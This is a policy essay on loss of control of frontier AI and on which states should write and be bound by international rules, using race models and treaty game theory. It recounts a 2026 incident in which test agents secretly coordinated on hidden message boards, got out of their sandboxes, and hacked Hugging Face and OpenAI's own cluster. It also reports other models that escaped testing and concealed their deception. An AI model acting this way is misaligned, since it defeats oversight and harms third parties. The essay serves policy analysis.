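# Which states should set international rules to prevent loss of control of advanced AI

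## Loss of control and the states that hold frontier AI

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Researchers worry about it mainly in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, develop these models, but a system that escaped human control could do harm in any country with valuable computer systems to break into. The reason for wanting international rules is that only a few governments are well placed to prevent a harm that could affect people in many countries. This imbalance is also a large part of why states argue about the rules.

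### What counts as loss of control

Experts define loss of control differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term when people have no reliable way to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. (The UN General Assembly established the Panel in August 2025, and its 40 members serve in a personal capacity.) Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, include the consequences in their definition. They define it as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain the system adequately and the results are unintended and potentially catastrophic. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, uses the term only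 when the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcome.

These differences would matter in a treaty, because a duty to report every loss of control could cover an incident under one definition but not the other. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human intervention) might move through another company's servers for a week before anyone notices and switches it off. This plausibly counts as loss of control under the Panel's wording, because people who need a week to notice do not reliably control the system. It probably does not count under the Institute's wording, provided the operator can undo the damage.

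The term also covers losses of control that happen at very different speeds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes both a system that quickly copies itself out of its developer's reach and a gradual disempowerment of people. A rule that requires developers to contain and test their models mostly addresses the fast kind.

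Misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, is a separate problem from loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, distinguished the two when he warned that AI might cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users" (The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*). A government can fight misuse by restricting who gets access to a model and punishing those who abuse it. These measures do little about a model that misbehaves when a well-meaning user or its own developer is using it. The categories can overlap, since someone could deliberately release an agent that nobody can recall.

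Ordinary malfunction also differs from misalignment, as the Panel's experts explain in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, misreads a request or makes a random mistake, and developers can often reduce such failures by making the system more competent. A misaligned system is capable, but its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its user intended. Making it more competent does not fix this and may make it worse, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

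Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?* recounts a case from Australia in which a man reportedly asked an AI agent to get him into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. It did what he had asked by means he had not intended, so it did not malfunction in the usual sense. But nobody lost control in the stronger sense, because staff could presumably have restored the booking.

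### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented warning so far came in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the behaviour to May.

OpenAI runs its training and testing in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's code can touch. In most of these runs, agents are supposed to work alone, and in many they are supposed to have no internet access. But they could reach an internal service called Artifactory, which they used to install software packages and which had a limited internet connection. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and replied, and the service became a message board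 that no one at OpenAI had planned. By 26 May, an agent had found a way to send requests to the open internet through Artifactory, and agents shared methods of this kind on the board.

On 4 July, agent activity overloaded the service and took it down. The next day, OpenAI's security team opened an incident, closed a known weakness and rebuilt Artifactory, which incidentally wiped the message board. The tests then resumed. An internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

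By 8 July the agents had a new board running, this time with messages hidden in directory names. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up and looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July one agent shared login credentials for Hugging Face it had found exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that around 700 took part in the attack, according to TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil*.

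No human directed these steps. In some of the reasoning that OpenAI recorded, agents described the attack as arguably unauthorised. One agent recognised that its instructions did not cover an outside company and paused, but another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Most of the agents already had the string they needed. They attacked because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the string. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

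Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, attributing it to what it called an autonomous agent framework that had taken many thousands of actions. It did not yet know which model was behind them, as Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports. OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether it was affected, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back towards OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July set off an investigation. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in that investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. According to Willison, OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were one. It said so publicly on 21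 July.

This sequence weakens the case for relying on developers to raise the alarm. Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public notice, and OpenAI took another four days to find out that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Outside scrutiny was also limited. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window leaves out the missed signals in May and nearly all of the week in which the agents worked their way into OpenAI's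 cluster.

Researchers disagree about whether the incidents were a loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says they were. In remarks quoted in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*, he argues that OpenAI lost a large part of its own computing infrastructure to the agents. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Anadolu that he regards the incidents as alignment problems and that the scenario in which AI becomes too capable for humans to control has not happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the writer Samuel Hammond, who distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as here, from a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control.

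The agents meet half of the definition at the head of this section. They acted outside human direction for weeks, but once people understood what was happening, they could stop it. OpenAI halted the runs, revoked credentials and quarantined the main model's weights, the trained parameters without which it cannot run. The disclosed damage was modest. Scientific American reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. "Warning" therefore seems the right word, although the episode mainly showed that people did not notice in time. Because these agents were mostly trying to pass an exam, it hardly tested whether people could stop agents focused on resisting a shutdown.

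Thickstun also suspects the companies of talking up their systems, since publicity brings investment and OpenAI might benefit from regulation centred on large developers. That is a fair reason to discount OpenAI's description of the affair as a "warning shot", but it does not explain away the evidence. Hugging Face, the target, reported the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role in it. Anthropic then reviewed its tests and disclosed that its Claude models had escaped testing environments on three occasions, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no models, said on 4 August that a model by Anthropic and one by OpenAI had acted with more autonomy and deception than it had seen in any earlier case. In the gravest example, Anadolu reports, Anthropic's Mythos used fake accounts to pose as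 real people, gained access to a service for use in attempted cyberattacks, and then tried to conceal what it had done.

### The Scientific Panel's brief

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the Panel published its first thematic brief, on what the incident meant. Bengio summarized its argument as three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: the system has a goal that conflicts with what people intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment gives it room to do so. Researchers had long described these conditions in theory, but he said that all three occurred together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory.

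The brief supports two diagnoses, which call for different remedies. The first, which the Panel calls the default interpretation, is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not advancing as fast as capabilities. If that were the full explanation, better isolation and faster monitoring would solve most of the problem. The second, more serious diagnosis is that current training methods can produce agents that form their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Stronger isolation would then help only temporarily, because an agent that understands a safeguard can plan around it, and a useful rule would have to cover how companies train their models. OpenAI's findings give the second diagnosis some support. Its researchers saw attempts to probe the testing environment become more common over the course of a training run that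 fed into the model, and training then reinforced that behaviour.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's page for the brief. It also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, and it notes that stopping these agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones. The press release uses stronger language, saying that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". Governments could therefore quote these documents to support either acting or waiting.

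The brief's evidence also covers only part of its subject. The Panel drew on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research, so the brief has the same gaps as what OpenAI chose to publish and what it asked METR to examine.

The Panel observes that an AI failure in one country can spread to others, and that any one company or government sees too few incidents to spot every new pattern. The Hugging Face case only partly illustrates this. The agents crossed from one company into another, but both companies have their headquarters in the United States, so one government could in principle have dealt with the whole affair. The wider claim is credible because the agents used exposed passwords and software flaws, which work the same way against a server in Nairobi or São Paulo. The brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, but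 it makes no recommendations and leaves the choice to governments.

### Where companies build frontier AI

The usual evidence that few countries hold frontier AI is their share of compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%, according to the July 2026 preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as cited in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Companies in the United States and China also develop almost all leading general-purpose models. These two countries are therefore the frontier states, meaning states whose territory hosts developers of frontier AI. Middle powers, such as Canada or Japan, are states with economic or diplomatic weight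 but no leading developer.

The 75–15–10 split is a good first approximation, but it leaves out several important things. A list of the 500 largest machines omits smaller ones and any that their owners keep secret. A tally of hardware by country does not show who rents it, and a company in one country can train a model on machines in another. The tally also does not separate machines that train new models from those that answer users' questions or do scientific work. It does not measure how efficiently developers use their chips, so a country with a fifth of American compute need not have models a fifth as good. Some states also matter because of what they supply, such as the equipment that makes advanced chips, even if they own few supercomputers.

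Policy depends more directly on the gap in capability and how long it lasts. According to The Straits Times, the Panel's preliminary report estimates that the complexity of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If, for example, a developer trails the leader by a year and both improve at this rate, the follower's models can complete tasks between a third and an eighth as complex as the leader's. A government interested in economic or military rivalry would consider that a wide gap, but a government worried about loss of control would see a twelve-month delay, because a dangerous ability is no less dangerous when the follower's model acquires it.

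OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach capabilities comparable to those of the July agents soon. It gives no date or measurement for this forecast, and it has an interest in persuading governments that the problem is not its alone. Still, open-source models present a real difficulty. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. OpenAI could quarantine the weights of the model behind the attack because it held the only authorised copies. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this after publication, and control could then fail in any country where someone has the hardware to run the model.

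Most countries lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them, according to the Panel's preliminary report (quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*). They depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit. Even governments with more expertise often rely on the limited test data that companies choose to disclose.

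### The forms a rule can take

A rule about loss of control can take several legal forms, which bind different parties. National law binds the people and companies within a state's jurisdiction, and that state's courts and regulators can enforce it. A treaty binds the states that consent to it. It usually applies to companies indirectly, because each state agrees to impose the treaty's duties on its own developers through national law.

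Twenty-two countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, adopted a political declaration on the day the Panel's brief appeared. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the declaration states that AI must remain under human direction and control and points to the need for an independent supervisory body. Political declarations are not legally binding, but governments use them to record a shared position, sometimes as a step towards a treaty.

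A technical standard is a detailed specification, for instance of how a developer should isolate an agent during testing. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law, contract or treaty makes it compulsory. Even a voluntary standard can supply much of the practical detail that laws need, since a law that demands "adequate containment" gives developers little guidance until someone specifies what counts as adequate.

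Whatever form the rules take, which states they must bind is a separate question from which states may write them, though people often treat the two as one. The first depends on which states host developers who could build a dangerous system, how soon others will join them, and whether a single state outside the agreement could undo what the rest achieve. The second is about entitlement, and a state with no AI laboratory may have a strong claim to help write the rules because its people bear the risk and had no part in creating it. The two groups of states can differ. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover the countries with nine-tenths of the compute in the Panel's ranking but give the other 191 members of the United Nations no vote. A treaty among those 191 could have far wider consent, but it would have placed no duty on the United States to supervise the tests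 from which the July agents escaped.

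## How many states the rules must bind

A rule about loss of control might have to bind one state, a few or nearly all of them, depending on how a careless state could undermine the others' precautions. A careless state could overtake a careful rival and build a dangerous system first, but only if it had developers near the frontier. It could also mishandle a system that is already capable enough to escape. Many more states might be able to do that, because it requires only access to such a system.

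### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster caused by any team at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

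The teams can be states. Suppose two states know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ, because its AI succeeds with that probability and success is worth 1. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard then receives 1 − e. The laggard does better by overtaking when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So a leader that wants to stay ahead cannot set s above Δ/e. If Δ is at least e, it can take full precautions.

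With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The leader might prefer 0.9, but the laggard could then win with just under 0.7, which is better for the laggard than the 0.45 it would get by staying behind. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can raise s to 0.8, and the risk drops to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, derive it as the limiting case of a broader model in which luck also affects who wins.

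This is why one careful state may not be enough. The leader in the example would take every precaution if it had no close rival, but it gives most of them up because it would otherwise lose to one that takes fewer.

Adding teams usually makes things worse, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. For teams with maximum enmity (e = 1) and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a disaster risk of 42% with two teams and 67% with five, if everyone knows everyone's capability. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

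Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that more information increases the risk. In the two-team example the risk is 42% when capabilities are public, 33% when each team knows only its own, and zero when no team knows even that. This would be a problem for an agreement that requires members to disclose their progress to each other. But the finding depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that when luck plays a large enough part, public information is safer than private information, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. They cite the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States raced to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4.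 Nobody has measured how decisive a small lead in AI would be, so we can't tell from these models whether disclosure would slow the AI race or intensify it.

### An agreement with a state outside it

Armstrong and colleagues' race model does not include agreements. The following extension is not in their paper, but it uses only their definitions. Suppose that a group of states adopts a common safety floor s* and keeps to it, and that an outsider trails the leading member by Δ. The outsider gets just under s* − Δ if it overtakes and (1 − e)s* if it stays behind, so it gains by cutting safety and overtaking whenever it trails by less than e × s*.

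With a floor of 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5, that critical gap is 0.45. An outsider trailing by 0.3 wins at a safety level just under 0.6, which raises the disaster risk for everyone, including members, from 10% to just over 40%. An outsider trailing by 0.5 would have to go below 0.4 to win, so it prefers to let the members finish first, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.45. In this model the rules must bind only the states close enough to gain by overtaking, and the number of other states makes no difference.

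A gap of 1 is the progress a developer would gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them saved a year, a gap of 0.45 would be a little over five months. The shares of compute in the previous section don't measure this gap. Estimating it would require knowing both how far apart developers are and how much their precautions delay them.

The formula also implies that stricter rules have to cover more states, because they slow their members more. A floor of 0.6 is safe from any outsider more than 0.3 behind, while a floor of 0.9 is safe only from those more than 0.45 behind. Lower enmity helps here too, reducing the critical gap for the 0.9 floor to 0.225 at e = 0.25.

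A lone outsider does less damage when it is very close behind the leader. If it trails by 0.1, it can win with safety just under 0.8, which puts the risk of disaster just over 20%. In an open race between the same two states, the leader would cut its safety to 0.2 and the risk would be 80%. So a rule that binds only the leader would still help a lot, provided the leader cannot get out of it. That condition is hard to meet, because once the outsider has settled just under 0.8, the leader could win again by cutting its own safety to slightly below 0.9. The outsider would respond, and the race would resume. A voluntary policy would not prevent this, because the leader could drop it at any time.

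If there is a second outsider that trails the first by only 0.05, the two race each other, and the one in front has to lower its caution to 0.1 to stay ahead. The disaster risk is then 90%, however careful the members are.

### Weakest links

In the race model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. The Hugging Face incident suggests that this is too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, and a developer in third place runs tests too. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's precautions affect the risk. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the protection. When enmity is 0.5 and neither state knows its own capability, their formula gives a safety level a quarter lower if both states' precautions count equally than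 if only the winner's count, provided that neither state was already at total safety.

In *Why cooperate?*, Columbia University economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods (benefits that reach every country whether or not it helps provide them) by whose effort decides the outcome. One state or a small group can supply a "single best effort" good for everyone, for example by deflecting an asteroid. A "weakest link" good depends on the states that contribute least. Smallpox eradication was like this, since the virus could have spread again from any country where it survived. Other goods depend on the combined efforts of all states, and Barrett treats mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, as a further kind of problem.

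Preventing loss of control requires both research and restraint. Research into how to control AI is close to a single-best-effort problem, because one laboratory could find a method and publish it for everyone. But using that method requires restraint if it slows developers down, and restraint looks like a weakest-link problem, because one careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

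But the comparison with smallpox is imperfect, because the virus could survive almost anywhere, while a country with no access to a dangerous model cannot lose control of one. The weakest link is therefore the weakest of the states that could host such a system. This group is small today, but it will grow as followers reach abilities that only the leaders now have. A treaty could start with the right members and have too few some years later, even if every member complied.

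Some failures are limited, like that of the July agents, which did modest damage before people stopped them. Harms of that size add up across countries, so a treaty that covered most developers would prevent most of them. The case for including every capable state depends on the possibility of a failure that nobody can reverse.

### Treaties that states have reason to keep

No world government can make states join a treaty, even if it is clear which states the treaty must bind. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating, given what the others do. Barrett (1998) argues that the real constraint on international cooperation is deterring free riders rather than enforcing compliance. A state that finds a treaty too burdensome can refuse to sign it rather than violate it, or hold out until it requires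 very little. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) says that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, and warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy.

In *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, Barrett attributes the success of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 to five features: it banned sealing at sea, redivided the catch, enforced participation, enforced compliance and deterred newcomers. Two of these are easy to overlook in discussions of AI. Redividing the catch gave states something in return for what they gave up, and deterring newcomers kept the hunt from moving to countries outside the treaty.

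A trade of this kind might also work for technology. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact that both sides have reason to keep, in which the leader shares some of its other discoveries and the laggard stays away from one kind of technology in return. In the race model, sharing lowers e because the laggard minds less about losing if it gets some of the benefits, and the critical gap shrinks.

How many states the rules must bind depends largely on what sort of problem the states face. Barrett (2016) finds in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* that states generally struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. In a coordination problem, each state wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each is tempted to defect whatever the others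 do. If loss of control frightens governments enough, the AI race might become a coordination problem, and a treaty would then mainly have to assure each state that the others will do their part.

### Whether fear of losing control is enough

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models when two countries would race to build AGI and when they could both hold back. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B, but if either accelerates, both lose c. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x of beating an accelerating rival. If its rival holds back, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating but loses c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so both countries accelerate if c is below 2, and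 mutual restraint becomes stable if c is above 2.

Mutual acceleration, though, stays stable however large c is. If the rival accelerates anyway, a country suffers c whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too. Tan (2025) makes a similar but much gloomier argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He models a race already under way, in which the catastrophe appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. A larger catastrophe therefore widens what he calls the "suicide region", the set of conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it, without slowing the race. He concludes that smaller disasters would not deter states either, because the winner would still take everything.

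How many states the rules must bind depends mainly on whether one state's restraint lowers the risk of ruin. Restraint helps, even in the middle of a race, if each careless developer adds a risk of its own, but not if the rival will run the same risk regardless. Tan assumes that the second mover faces the same chance of ruin whatever it does. This seems too strong for AI, where a developer's own tests can go wrong. It is closer to the truth for a state that is certain its rival will never slow down, and such a state would be very hard to recruit by telling it about the danger.

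Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give the danger more weight in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race. They express the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. States either pause or race, and if a state that races wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formulas, applied to their winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty, imply that two evenly matched states both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

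The results change when one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2 on Roussel and colleagues' scale, the leader pauses regardless of its rival once C exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It suggests that the hardest state to bring into an agreement is a capable one in second place. According to the extension above, the agreement cannot leave that state out.

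These figures depend on inputs such as the 15%, which comes from surveys of experts. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models the same kind of contest and finds that laggards do not always gamble. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up.

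Governments' beliefs also matter more than the facts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A government that thinks this way has a low C, however much harm losing control would actually do.

### An experiment with a known and an unknown threshold

In practice, governments will not know C or how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it. Uncertainty about that capability threshold may harm cooperation more. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect of both kinds of uncertainty with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the players.

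Students played in groups of ten, and each group played once. Each player had €11 to spend on up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip contributed to the group paid every player €0.05. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. A separate endowment of €20, which players could not spend on chips, ensured that nobody lost money overall. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

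In the basic version the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. Other groups knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had contributed. Each version had ten games.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed (chips) | Average group contribution (chips) | Games ending in catastrophe |
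|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 150.9 | 2 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 155.5 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166.3 | 77.2 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold and loss | 167.0 | 79.9 | 10 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold, even though they proposed higher targets. Only four of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold contributed enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss. Their chances were between 7% and 20%, and all four failed when the wheel was spun. Of the players who knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, while most of those who did not know it contributed less than their pledge.

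The payoffs explain why. When everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips, a player who contributes an equal share of 15 spends €6 and ends with €12.50, leaving the endowment aside. If that player contributes nothing while the others contribute their shares, the group misses the threshold and the player ends with €2.75. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth about €0.20 to the player who buys it, including the €0.05 return. Although the group as a whole gains €2 from the chip, no single player has a reason to buy it once only the expensive chips, at €1 each, are left.

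Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* argues on theoretical grounds that a treaty can hold without sanctions if states know where the threshold is and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs, because a defector would bring the catastrophe on itself. One defector can still make the treaty fail. In both of the basic games that ended in catastrophe, a single player had contributed far less than promised, and the rest of the group had left no margin for a shortfall.

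AI looks more like the version with the unknown threshold. Nobody can say which capability would put a system beyond human control, and the Scientific Panel declined to estimate the probability or timing of such an event. A government can always assume that the next model will be safe. The experiment gives a reason to expect that governments will declare ambitious goals, make weak commitments, and then fail to meet even those commitments.

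Cooperation on AI is harder than in the Magdeburg game, partly because a state that cheats on an agreement might win the AI race, whereas a player who cheated saved a few euros. The students also had the same money and the same stake, which states do not.

Other differences from the experiment make cooperation easier for states. Each of the ten players got a tenth of the benefit from each chip. If two players had shared the same €2, each would have gained €1 from a chip that cost €1, and the temptation to free-ride would have mostly disappeared. This favours an agreement among very few states, as long as only a few can cause the harm. The students also chose once, blindly, while governments can watch for warnings and adjust. On balance, I trust the direction of the result but not its size.

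In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation holds when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fails when it is large, with a sharp change in between. Research that narrows down where the danger begins could therefore make agreement easier. Negotiators cannot get the same effect by picking a capability threshold themselves, because crossing it would not in itself cause a disaster. An agreed threshold deters states only if they believe that real danger lies just beyond it.

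### Firms, relocation and copied models

All these models treat the players as fixed, and most treat them as states. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, while *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the race model with firms as the players. Both descriptions are partly right. Several American companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones, and the gaps between them may be smaller than the gap between the two countries. An agreement between governments would slow that domestic race only if each government imposed the floor on all its own developers, in which case a treaty between two states could bind a dozen competing firms. Each government would also need to know what its firms were doing, which even the firms' leaders may not know. In July, the OpenAI leaders handling the outage did not know about their own agents'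 message board.

A developer that finds its home state's rules too strict could also move its staff and model weights to a state with weaker rules and train its models on rented computers there. In the extended race model, a host state that trailed by 0.7 might then trail by 0.2, well within the critical gap of 0.45. So the rules may have to bind some states that could not build a frontier model themselves but could host a foreign developer that can.

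It is unclear how many developers would leave. Those that did would give up customers, investors and government contracts, and large training runs need chips and electricity that few places can supply at short notice. Members could also write rules that apply to their companies abroad, so fewer host states would have to sign. Those rules would not cover a new company that had never been based in a member state.

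When model weights are published, a state's distance from the frontier is a poor guide to whether the rules must bind it, because anyone able to run a published model starts from that model's level. If the best published model is within the critical gap, so is every state with enough computing power to improve it. If the published model is already dangerous, nobody needs to improve it. A rule on publication would have to bind every state whose developers could release such a model, because a single release would make it available to anyone able to run it.

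Someone who steals a model's weights can also go from far behind to level with the leader without doing the research. A thief is unlikely to respect a treaty, so the useful duty is to keep the weights secure. This duty has to bind fewer states, only those where developers hold the weights.

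## What gives a state a say in the rules

A treaty on loss of control might place duties on only a few states, but many more governments want a part in writing it. They usually argue that a country needs a seat at the table where others make the rules. The best-known version comes from *Davos 2026* (2026), Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's address to the World Economic Forum that January. He urged middle powers to cooperate, warning that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". He was talking mostly about trade, defence and supply chains, and mentioned AI only in passing. Others have since applied the line to AI, where it covers three separate claims.

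### Three claims in one slogan

One claim is that rules will bind the frontier states only if those states help to make them. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to have assumed this in June 2026, when they called for a coalition against AI risks under American leadership. Carney agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The reasoning is that nobody can force the United States or China into a treaty, and that neither will accept a text that others wrote.

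Powerful states sometimes accept a treaty that others wrote. France and China took no part in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, yet both joined in 1992. It helped that the treaty let them keep their own weapons. A state at the frontier of AI also needs terms it can accept, and helping to write them is the surest way to get them, though not the only one. If drafters ignore what powerful states would accept, those states may stay out, as happened with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted for in 2017 but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

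Another claim is that a state with neither frontier AI nor something the frontier states need will live under rules that others write. This is closest to what Carney meant. He said great powers have the market size, military capacity and leverage to dictate terms, while middle powers that bargain with them one at a time "compete with each other to be the most accommodating". When he presented Canada's AI strategy in June, he said the country lacked the leverage to push back against foreign AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026).

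The claim about influence assumes that states bargain over rules, and that a state gets its way because it can withhold something. It also assumes that a state that took no part in the negotiations cannot ignore the result. Syed Akbaruddin, formerly India's ambassador to the United Nations, argues in the Hindustan Times that if the countries with the strongest models dominate the writing of safety standards, access to their markets and technology could depend on those standards. A country that never agreed to the standards would then have to comply with them to buy the technology.

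The remaining claim, about legitimacy, is that people exposed to a risk should have a voice in managing it. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records Stuart Russell arguing along these lines at a New Delhi panel in February. He said that harms such as loss of control cross borders, and he praised India for championing the idea that everyone on Earth should have a say. The argument depends on three premises: that a failure in one country can hurt people in another, that those people are entitled to some say over the danger, and that a seat for their government gives them that say.

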